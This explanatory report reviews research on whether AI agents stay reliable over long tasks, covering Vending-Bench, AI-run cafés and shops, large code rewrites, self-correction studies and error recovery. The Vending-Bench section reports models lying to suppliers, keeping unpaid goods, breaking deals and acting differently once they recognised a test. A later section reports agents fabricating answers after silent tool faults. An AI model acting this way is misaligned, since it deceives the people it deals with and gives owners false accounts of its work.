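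| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |

The performance of the three larger models fell much faster than a constant hazard rate would predict, which is good evidence that the hazard rate rose on this task. Across all four kinds of task, though, a constant rate best described the results in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal also found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the averages include steps taken after a mistake. Agents rarely recovered from mistakes, so accuracy would have fallen even if the chance of a first mistake had stayed the same.

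To test whether a growing context was making models less reliable, Mittal shortened the history but kept the number of steps the same. The models did worse, apparently because they lost intermediate work they still needed. Sinha and colleagues found that a shorter history helped, but their running-total task required no such work.

The studies disagree partly because they measure length differently. A task that takes a human an hour can take an agent five actions or fifty, while each step in Mittal's chain is one agent action. The tasks also differ in whether the agent can recover from a mistake. In artificial tasks, one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, whereas a coding agent can run a test and fix the fault. Khanal and colleagues, like METR, compare different tasks at different lengths, so differences in difficulty can be mistaken for changes in the agent.

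To find out whether agents become less reliable as they work, Zhao proposes testing them repeatedly on the same task at several lengths. A researcher could take a four-hour programming job, add a test after each hour's work, and run an agent on it many times. The hazard rate for the third hour would be the share of runs that fail in that hour among those that passed the first two tests. Because some hours of the job may be harder than others, the researcher would also start fresh agents at the two-hour mark with correct work already in place. If the fresh agents failed just as often in the third hour, the difficulty of that part of the job would explain the failure rate. If they failed less often, the agents that had worked from the beginning must have become less reliable along the way.

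## Do agents stay on course through months of open-ended work?

Zhao's experiment requires a job that can be tested after every hour of work, and much long work can't be. A shopkeeper's aims shift as seasons, suppliers and customers change. A bad order in March may only show up as unsold stock in May, when many other decisions could have caused it. A coding agent can stop when its tests pass, but a shopkeeper has no test for whether the work is done or whether a different shop would have earned more.

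### A simulated year with a vending machine

The best-known test of this kind is *Vending-Bench 2* from Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run businesses to find out how they fail. An agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and tries to have as much money in the bank as possible after a year. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It can also write notes and set itself reminders. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries can arrive late, and customers can demand refunds. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the average final balance over five runs.

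The table gives selected results up to mid-November 2026. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Those for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Grok models come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs ran each new model six times.

| Model | Average final balance | Spread, where published |
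| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | – |

Andon Labs doesn't explain its ± figures. If they are standard deviations, a typical run of Claude Opus 5 ended within about $2,100 of its average. If they are standard errors, which measure uncertainty in the average, single runs varied more than twice as much. Either way, Gemini 4 Carbon's $970 lead over GPT-6 Astra is too small to show which is better.

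According to Epoch AI, the designers estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times the best model's balance. This figure is a calculation, not a record of what people earned.

The best models seem to keep working for the whole year. Andon Labs found that they used their tools at a steady rate throughout. This is very different from how models behaved in the first version of the test, although an agent can keep using its tools steadily and still make worse decisions.

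### From breakdowns to bad bargains

Andon Labs released that version in February 2025. In Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with the company's founders, Lukas Petersson describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that it was closing the business. The simulation had no way to close it and kept charging the $2 daily fee. Claude reported this to the FBI as cybercrime and, when nobody replied, sent increasingly frantic messages in capital letters.

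A growing context can't have caused this, because the software showed the model a fixed-length window of recent history. One interviewer suggested repetition was the cause, since the model kept seeing its own failed attempts to quit. That would resemble the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in simple arithmetic. The founders say newer models always survive the full year.

Newer models' failures look more like poor business decisions. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but ran the business worse. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered reading the paper about it. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed down. 新智元 reports that it placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks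 this caution explains only part of the poor result.

Other models bargained hard but dishonestly. Claude Opus 5.5 once reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged these lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. In a simulated contest between rival vending machines, reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These agents were still pursuing the goal they were given, though in ways most owners would not want, so their dishonesty is not a loss of coherence.

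### What a bank balance leaves out

The final balance includes money gained by lying, with no penalty, and doesn't subtract the cost of running the agent. By Andon Labs' figures, a simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which earns 93% as much as Astra.

The balance also doesn't separate staying on course from being good at business. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) linked the drop in Claude Opus 4.8's score to Anthropic's decision to remove a part of its training meant to teach business skills. If he is right, a model's score on this test can fall by thousands of dollars without the model becoming worse at long work in general.

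Results are also harder to interpret when a model detects that it is in a simulation. Petersson describes one that considered refusing a refund because a simulated customer can't be harmed. Refusing would raise the model's balance without showing how it would treat a real person.

### Shops with real customers

Andon Labs and Anthropic have therefore also had agents run real shops. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while people restocked the machines and helped with orders for a fee. The shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

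A café in Stockholm that opened in mid-April 2026 has provided a longer record. Its manager was a Gemini agent called Mona, working with human baristas. Mona arranged the electricity, hired staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. But Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that by 12 May Mona had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on setup, while the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee blamed Mona's limited context, saying that it forgot past orders once they dropped out.

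Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with OpenAI models, first GPT-5.5 and then a newer one, but the café was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model cost as much to run as the café took in, or more. One reason, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026), is that Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether over the summer because some pastries were going to waste, so people who came in for lunch left.

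The café's records showed the cost of wasted pastries but not the sales lost to an empty counter. Petersson describes a similar problem with the opening hours. When asked to justify them, the agent said they were ideal because the café made no sales at other times, but the café had never been open at other times. A test with a right answer would have revealed this mistake immediately, but in the café it could have gone uncorrected for months.

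A Claude agent at a shop in San Francisco dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

These are single cases. No human manager ran the same café for comparison, and the change of model came after the publicity around the opening had faded. Petersson's remedy is to copy a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's whole history, and continue it in simulation. His team can then repeat one decision many times with different models.

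On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs began a trial with more real businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists losses of $18 to $503. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent little. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. Three days is too short to judge a new business or to test whether an agent stays on course.

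### Half a million lines in 11 days

Agents have done far better at some very large programming jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines, and the translation took 11 days under one engineer's supervision. In November, Engineer's Codex reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. That took about three and a half months and $120,000 worth of AI use. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

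People oversaw both jobs, but that doesn't fully explain how agents could do so much work when small errors add up so quickly. Much of the explanation is that a rewrite starts with a working program, which the agent can use to answer almost any question about what the new one should do. If the two programs give different results for the same input, the agent knows that something is wrong and roughly where to look.

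Suppose a program has 1,000 parts and an agent has a 95% chance of translating each one correctly. Without tests, about 50 parts will be faulty, and the chance of a perfect translation is practically zero. If tests catch 98% of the faults, and the agent redoes each part until it passes, only about one faulty part will remain. The tests turn one long task into 1,000 short ones. They also let several agents work at once, and everyone can see how much is left to do and when to stop.

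Tests catch only the faults they cover, and they can't show whether a rewrite is worth doing. In both cases, people had decided that it was before the agents began. The café agent had to choose its own aims, such as reducing waste, and had no older, successful café to compare its own with.

### Whole freelance projects

Freelance work falls between the two. The client supplies a brief and the job has an end, but a person has to judge the result. The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web design. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of professional work, worth $200. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists a total of over 6,000 hours for the projects, an average of over 25 hours each, so some must be much longer than the median.

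An agent does a whole project, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Import AI (2026) reports that the highest rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The July figure does not cover models released since then, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

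By July the leading models had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks of similar length, so 16% is low. But many of the projects require visual skills that programming tasks don't, so open-endedness may not be the reason. The index also leaves out much of what makes a job open-ended. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

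### Is the gap growing?

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. There is good reason to expect such a gap, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can score millions of attempts at a coding problem, but an attempt at running a café takes months to produce one uncertain result. Checkable answers also help after training, since an agent can discard any code that fails its tests.

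Some of the 2026 evidence is consistent with this. Agents rewrote Bun and GitHub's software that year but failed to run a café at a profit. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. On Vending-Bench 2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both earned less than Claude Opus 4.7, which is months older, but this is weak support if Anthropic's training choices explain the decline. Across all companies' models, the best balance on the benchmark roughly doubled between Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Gemini 4 Carbon in November.

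Other results suggest that AI is getting better at open-ended work too. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which depend on human judgement, rose more than sixfold in nine months. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers gave over 60,000 ratings of AI's performance on more than 6,000 workplace tasks. The ratings showed broad, gradual improvement and little sign of sudden jumps confined to narrow groups of tasks. But the study included only text-based tasks suited to a language model, so it provides little evidence about whether AI can run something for months.

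Whether the gap is growing also depends on how one measures it. If the best score on a hypothetical checkable test rose from 50% to 90% while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16.1%, the gap would grow from 47.5 to 73.9 percentage points. But the odds of success (successes divided by failures) would rise ninefold on the checkable test and about seven and a half times on the index. By that measure, the two would improve at nearly the same rate, though the index would start much lower.

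## Can a model correct its own answer without outside help?

An agent with no tests to run, like the one managing the café, can only catch a mistake by looking over its own work. This carries a risk, because the model may change an answer that was right. Suppose a model gets a share a of its first answers right. When it revises them, it spoils a share b of the right answers and fixes a share f of the wrong ones. Its accuracy after revision is

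a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, then spoils 5% of its right answers and fixes 15% of its wrong ones when it revises, it loses four right answers and gains three. Its accuracy falls to 79%, although it is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Revision raises accuracy only if the ratio of the fix rate to the spoil rate is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy. That threshold is 4 for a model that starts at 80%, 1 for one that starts at 50% and 19 for one that starts at 95%.

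A study has to report both how often a model fixes its wrong answers and how often it spoils its right ones, because the change in accuracy doesn't reveal either rate. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) describes two models that each fixed 35% of their wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B first got only 17% of school maths problems right, so it gained 25.5 percentage points even though it spoiled 19% of its right answers. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89% on yes-or-no questions about a text and lost 1.1 points, even though it spoiled just 5% of its right answers. At the smaller model's rates, a model that started at 80% would fall to about 72%.

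### How the early gains disappeared

In 2023 several research groups reported that models could improve their answers by criticising them. In the best-known method, Self-Refine, a model writes feedback on its own answer, uses the feedback to write a new one, and repeats. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, put Self-Refine's average gain at 20% across tasks, though it helped much less with mathematics. Two other methods, RCI and Reflexion, also reported large gains.

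Huang and colleagues repeated some of these experiments later in 2023 and found that the gains from RCI and Reflexion came from using the answer key to decide when to stop revising, which sets b to zero. Even random guessing would raise the score on a multiple-choice test under this rule. The table shows the results of up to two rounds of revision when the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer.

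| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Some of these drops are small. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions in each test, so its drop on the common-sense questions amounts to four fewer correct answers. But GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 also did worse after revising, and Llama 2 fell from 62% to 36.5% on school maths.

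The transcripts show that revision can correct an error or introduce one. In one problem, a quarter of the guests invited to a party won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests twice when working out how many gift bags to buy, then noticed this on review and corrected the cost from $18 to $24. In another, it correctly worked out what a man spends on yogurt at $2.50 a day, but when prompted to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake it hadn't made.

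An instruction to find problems implies that there are some, but GPT-4 Turbo still lost accuracy with a more neutral prompt stating that the answer might be correct or incorrect. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was right.

Huang and colleagues also found that Self-Refine had benefited from a poor first prompt. One of its tasks was to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words, but only the later prompts made clear that every word had to appear. In the original experiment, revision raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. When they put the full instruction in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 used 82% of the words on the first attempt and 75% after revising.

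A similar problem may explain the large gain that Zhang reports for Llama-3.1-8B. The model's starting score of 17% on school maths is suspiciously low, given that Llama 2, an older but much larger model, scored 62% on a sample of the same problems.

Revision also takes extra computing power, which could instead be used to have the model answer the question several times from scratch and take the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared this kind of voting with a "debate" in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised one another's answers. On school maths, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time, while debate reached 83.0% and voting 88.2% with nine responses each. Debate helped, apparently because it combined several attempts, but voting did that better.

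Kamoi and colleagues made this comparison a requirement for any claim that self-correction is better than other methods. In their survey of work up to May 2024, they found no convincing case of a model improving its best first answers to general questions just by being prompted to review them. Models could usually revise well when given reliable criticism, but they couldn't produce it themselves. Asking a second copy of the model for criticism doesn't solve this problem. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, a critic that sees no new evidence is just drawing another inference from much the same information.

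Kamoi and colleagues found exceptions in tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

### The same mistake in two places

A model that leaves a mistake uncorrected may lack the knowledge to fix it, or may have the knowledge but fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by planting the same mistake, for the same question, either in the user's message or in text that the model treats as its own answer so far. If the model corrects the mistake in the user's message but not in its own answer, a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

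Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (success with the model's own mistake / success with the user's mistake).

A model that corrects 80% of the mistakes in users' messages but only 20% of those in its own answers has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that do not reason before answering was 64.5%. The table shows the average share of mistakes these models corrected in each of three sets. In the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake and let the model continue.

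| Type of mistake | In a user's message | In the model's own answer | In its own answer, then "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple slips, such as 1 + 1 = 3 | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| Mistakes inserted into school maths solutions | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Real mistakes by language models in harder maths | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Models can fail to correct errors in their own answers that they would correct in a user's message. Adding "Wait" to the answer reduced this blind spot by 89.3% on average, and adding "But" or "However" reduced it by less. Strong models have the blind spot too: Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of simple errors in users' messages but only 42.7% of the same errors in its own answers.

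Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Ordinary training conversations mostly show finished, correct answers, and the typical example in the collections he examined contained no phrase such as "wait" or "hold on". Collections of text written by reasoning models contain dozens of such phrases per example. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning-model text, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

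He also found that the model's internal values differed depending on whether it was reading its own mistake or the user's. When he shifted those values towards the ones for the user's mistake, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 26% of its own school maths mistakes, up from 2%. An equally large shift in a random direction had no effect. This is good evidence that the model was less likely to correct the mistakes because it treated the text as its own.

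Reasoning models correct their own mistakes about as often as they correct users' mistakes, and some correct their own slightly more often. The clearest comparison uses Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, it corrected 12% of the mistakes planted in its own answers. With reasoning it corrected 84%, and without reasoning but with "Wait" added it corrected 87%.

Every item in the benchmark contains a mistake, so the scores measure only f. They don't show that adding "Wait" would make a model more accurate in normal use. A model that changed its answer whenever "Wait" was added would do well here but might replace many right answers with wrong ones elsewhere.

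Planted mistakes are also easier for a model to catch than its own. Tsui took mistakes that small models had made and missed, then showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, in which case no change of wording would have helped.

### Second thoughts in reasoning models

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer after writing it down. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined whether this checking improves the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, on five sets of maths problems. Another language model marked every place where a solution reached a possible final answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of its marks correct. The researchers counted everything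 after the first such answer as reflection.

Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates how well reflection works because it is a share of all reflections, including the many that follow a right answer, so it isn't the f in the formula. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and reflection adds two percentage points without making any right answers wrong, the model has fixed a tenth of its wrong answers, which is still a modest gain for so much text.

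More importantly, a model may do most of its correcting before it states any answer. If it sets up an equation, notices a wrong sign, fixes it and then solves the equation correctly, Kang and colleagues would count this as a correct first try. On the hardest problems, the first answer tended to appear later in the solution, which leaves more room for such corrections. The model has also already missed any mistakes that remain when it states an answer, so it isn't surprising that it seldom notices them afterwards.

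This would reconcile the study with Tsui's finding that reasoning models readily correct planted mistakes, since the model would have caught most of those while working. But neither study shows how many of its own mistakes a model repairs before giving its first answer. To find out, researchers would have to mark those repairs and measure how much accuracy drops when the model can't make them.

Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on solutions cut off after the first, second or later answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on solutions with six answers were about four points more accurate than those trained on solutions with one. Nearly all the improvement was in the first answer, and only 0.3 points came from better reflection. They suggest that the longer solutions showed several routes to the same result. The models might equally have learned to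 check their work earlier, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Where a second look helps

In June 2026, Stav and colleagues asked whether the usefulness of revision depends on the task. Their most checkable task was SAT, in which the model must set each variable to "true" or "false" so that every condition in a long list holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires testing each condition. They also used BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge.

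The table converts some of their results into the rates used in the formula.

| Model and task | First accuracy | Right answers spoiled (b) | Wrong answers fixed (f) | Accuracy after revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH (multiple choice) | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
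| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 27% | 16% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 63% | 17% | 20.0% |

The SAT result is strong evidence of self-correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed most of its wrong answers and changed none of its right ones, so it could tell them apart. All five models in the study improved on this task.

DeepSeek V3.1, in the last row, also improved, but for a different reason. It started with so few right answers that its score rose even though it changed nearly two thirds of them to wrong ones. A model that starts this low on a multiple-choice test can gain just by guessing again. The changes in the three middle rows are too small to be reliable.

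On BBEH problems, revision helped most where answers were easy to check or the reasoning was demanding, and little or not at all on tasks such as recommending a film. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with voting, so their results show that models can improve their own answers, but not whether revision is the best use of the extra computing.

Wan and colleagues found that revising answers can make a model less accurate even when the answers are easy to check. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and anyone can check a solution with simple arithmetic. But DeepSeek-R1 fell from 85% to 52% when it revised its answers with Self-Refine. Part of this drop could come from the procedure rather than the model's judgement. With a different, checklist-based method, o3-mini fell from 87% to exactly zero, which looks more like a problem with the format of its answers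 than a result of reconsidering them.

In their own method, the model isn't asked for criticism but writes a general description of the problem, with its variables and constraints, and uses this to produce a new answer. Average accuracy over five tasks rose from 34% to 51% for GPT-4o, but only from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. It is debatable whether this counts as self-correction, since asking for the same description before the first answer might have worked just as well.

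That doubt also applies to *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared eleven correction methods and reported the largest gains on difficult questions. One method, Self-Refine, raised the models' average score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 19% to 41%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so if the researchers kept that format, the models' first answers scored below the 25% expected from guessing and were hardly the best they could produce. Reasoning models gained little from the added methods and took much longer.

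Answers to open-ended tasks are often harder to check. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions. Each question had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy an existing question. On the first attempt, 23% of the questions were valid. Automatic graders then told the models which questions had failed. After the models explained the failures and tried again, 44% were valid.

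This was an easier test than intrinsic self-correction, because the models knew which answers to replace and couldn't spoil a valid one. Some of the improvement must have come from having another try. When a second attempt failed, it broke the same kind of rule as before 85% of the time, even though the model had just written advice on how to avoid that. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The graders were language models that agreed only moderately with people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

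Zhang's September 2026 study, the broadest of these, tested 29 open models. Asking for a revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths, and 9 of 26 on a test of reasoning about cause and effect. In a separate comparison of five ways to ask for a revision, all five lowered average accuracy on the reading questions. The neutral wording lowered it least, and pressing models to change their answers lowered it most.

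One way to reduce the harm is to revise only when the first answer looks doubtful. Zhang trained a simple program to decide when to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81% with its first answers, 72% when it always revised and 86% when the program decided. But on the cause-and-effect test, the program prevented Qwen3-Coder-30B from making revisions that would have raised its score from 56% to 84%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

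Stronger models may have less to gain from revising. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors than stronger ones, whose errors are deeper. If so, f, the share of errors corrected, falls as models improve, while the ratio needed for revision to help rises. Stav and colleagues' results only partly support this. On BBEH problems without answer options, Gemini 3 Pro Preview fixed 9% of its wrong answers and DeepSeek V3.1 fixed 22%, but on the multiple-choice problems Gemini fixed a larger share than Claude Haiku 4.5.

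None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the two rates are unknown for the leading models of late 2026.

### Training a model to revise

Besides prompting, training can get a model to correct itself. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, started with a model whose accuracy on maths problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. It changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed about 10% of its wrong answers.

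They first tried training the model to imitate good revisions. When they used only examples in which it had fixed a mistake, it fixed a few more wrong answers but spoiled even more right ones, perhaps because every example ended in a correction. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right prevented most of the damage, but revising still gained only 0.4 points. In another version, the model no longer turned any wrong answers into right ones or right answers into wrong ones.

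Imitation had a second weakness. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, and training changed which mistakes the model made. It got better at correcting the old mistakes but worse at correcting its new ones.

SCoRe is a two-stage reinforcement learning method in which a model practises correcting the mistakes it currently makes. The first stage rewards correct second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model. This prevents the model from learning to improve only its first answer and then repeat it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. The method needs an answer key only during training.

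After this training, revision raised accuracy on the maths problems by 4.4 points, whereas before it had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. Most of the difference came from the model replacing fewer right answers with wrong ones. The share of all problems on which it did this fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

SCoRe also did well in the comparison that had counted against earlier methods. For the same number of generated answers, using some for revision worked better than using all of them for separate first attempts. Wan and colleagues describe two later methods that extend the idea. S²R uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to check its answers as well as correct them, and STaSC trains small models on revisions they generated themselves.

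Reasoning models can learn the same habit without special training in revision. As Tsui points out, reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer also rewards the false starts and corrections that led to it. A model trained this way has often done much of its revising before it answers, which may be why asking it to recheck its answer adds so little.

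## Do agents recover from mistakes while they work?

A model that only rereads its answer has no other evidence to check it against. An agent can also run a test, read an error message or open the page it has just changed, and any of these may expose a mistake that rereading would miss. But mistakes are also harder to undo once an agent has acted on them, for example by overwriting a file or paying for a ticket.

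Recovery therefore has several parts. If the agent arranging the conference trip books the hotel for the wrong date, it has to notice the error, work out whether it typed the wrong date or the site changed it, cancel the booking and make a new one, and go back to buying the train ticket.

### Faults with and without an error message

Agents notice a problem most easily when the software reports it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools that six models used for tasks such as booking travel and trading shares. Some faults, such as a tool timing out or disappearing, produced an error message. Others produced a believable wrong result, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list with one item missing. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a believable wrong result. They also reported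 a problem in 26.8% of comparable runs where the tool had worked, so some of the 58.8% were probably false alarms.

Telling two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result made no measurable difference. Reasoning models detected faults about nine percentage points less often than non-reasoning models from the same families. They changed their next action more often but recovered at about the same rate.

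When a fault produces no error message, an agent may miss it and confidently give a wrong answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that received only half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The study covered 2,100 runs with planted faults. When the data was incomplete, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38% of runs. When the operating system refused access to a file, it did so in only 15% of runs, and in 78% it admitted failure or gave no answer.

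DeepSeek-V4 recovered in 68% of all runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 63%. DeepSeek fabricated an answer in 5.5% of runs and Claude in 19%. The difference in fabrication matters more to someone relying on the answers.

### How often agents recover from their own errors

Those faults came from the tools. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied agents' own mistakes, using 1,259 existing records of agents working on websites and in desktop software. Their dataset, ReInBench, released in October 2026, contains 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without outside help. In one run, an agent on an airline's website typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the site three steps later.

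Two models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, separately marked where each error began, where the agent showed that it had noticed, and where it recovered. They also had to state what would count as recovery, so an agent's claim to have fixed something was not enough. Three researchers checked every label and re-examined the whole run together when the models disagreed. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised the error but got past it by carrying on with the task.

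Recovery was usually quick. The median recovery took two steps on the tasks in the first three rows of the table and three steps on those in the last row, though one took 78. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Runs | Errors | Share recovered | Unrecovered errors per 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 35 |
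| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 31 |
| GPT-5 (different tasks and harness) | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered from a larger share of them, so it left a third as many unrepaired. Kimi K2.5 had a lower recovery rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer errors unrepaired because it made fewer. All four models date from 2025 or early 2026, and the leading models of late 2026 may do much better.

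Agents completed the task more often when they recovered from every error, but not when they recovered from only some. Among runs with at least one error, the completion rate was 60.0% with full recovery, 18.0% with partial recovery and 20.6% with no recovery. These rates don't show how much recovery helped, because on easy tasks it is easier both to recover from errors and to finish. Partial recovery also requires at least two errors, so those runs probably involved harder tasks.

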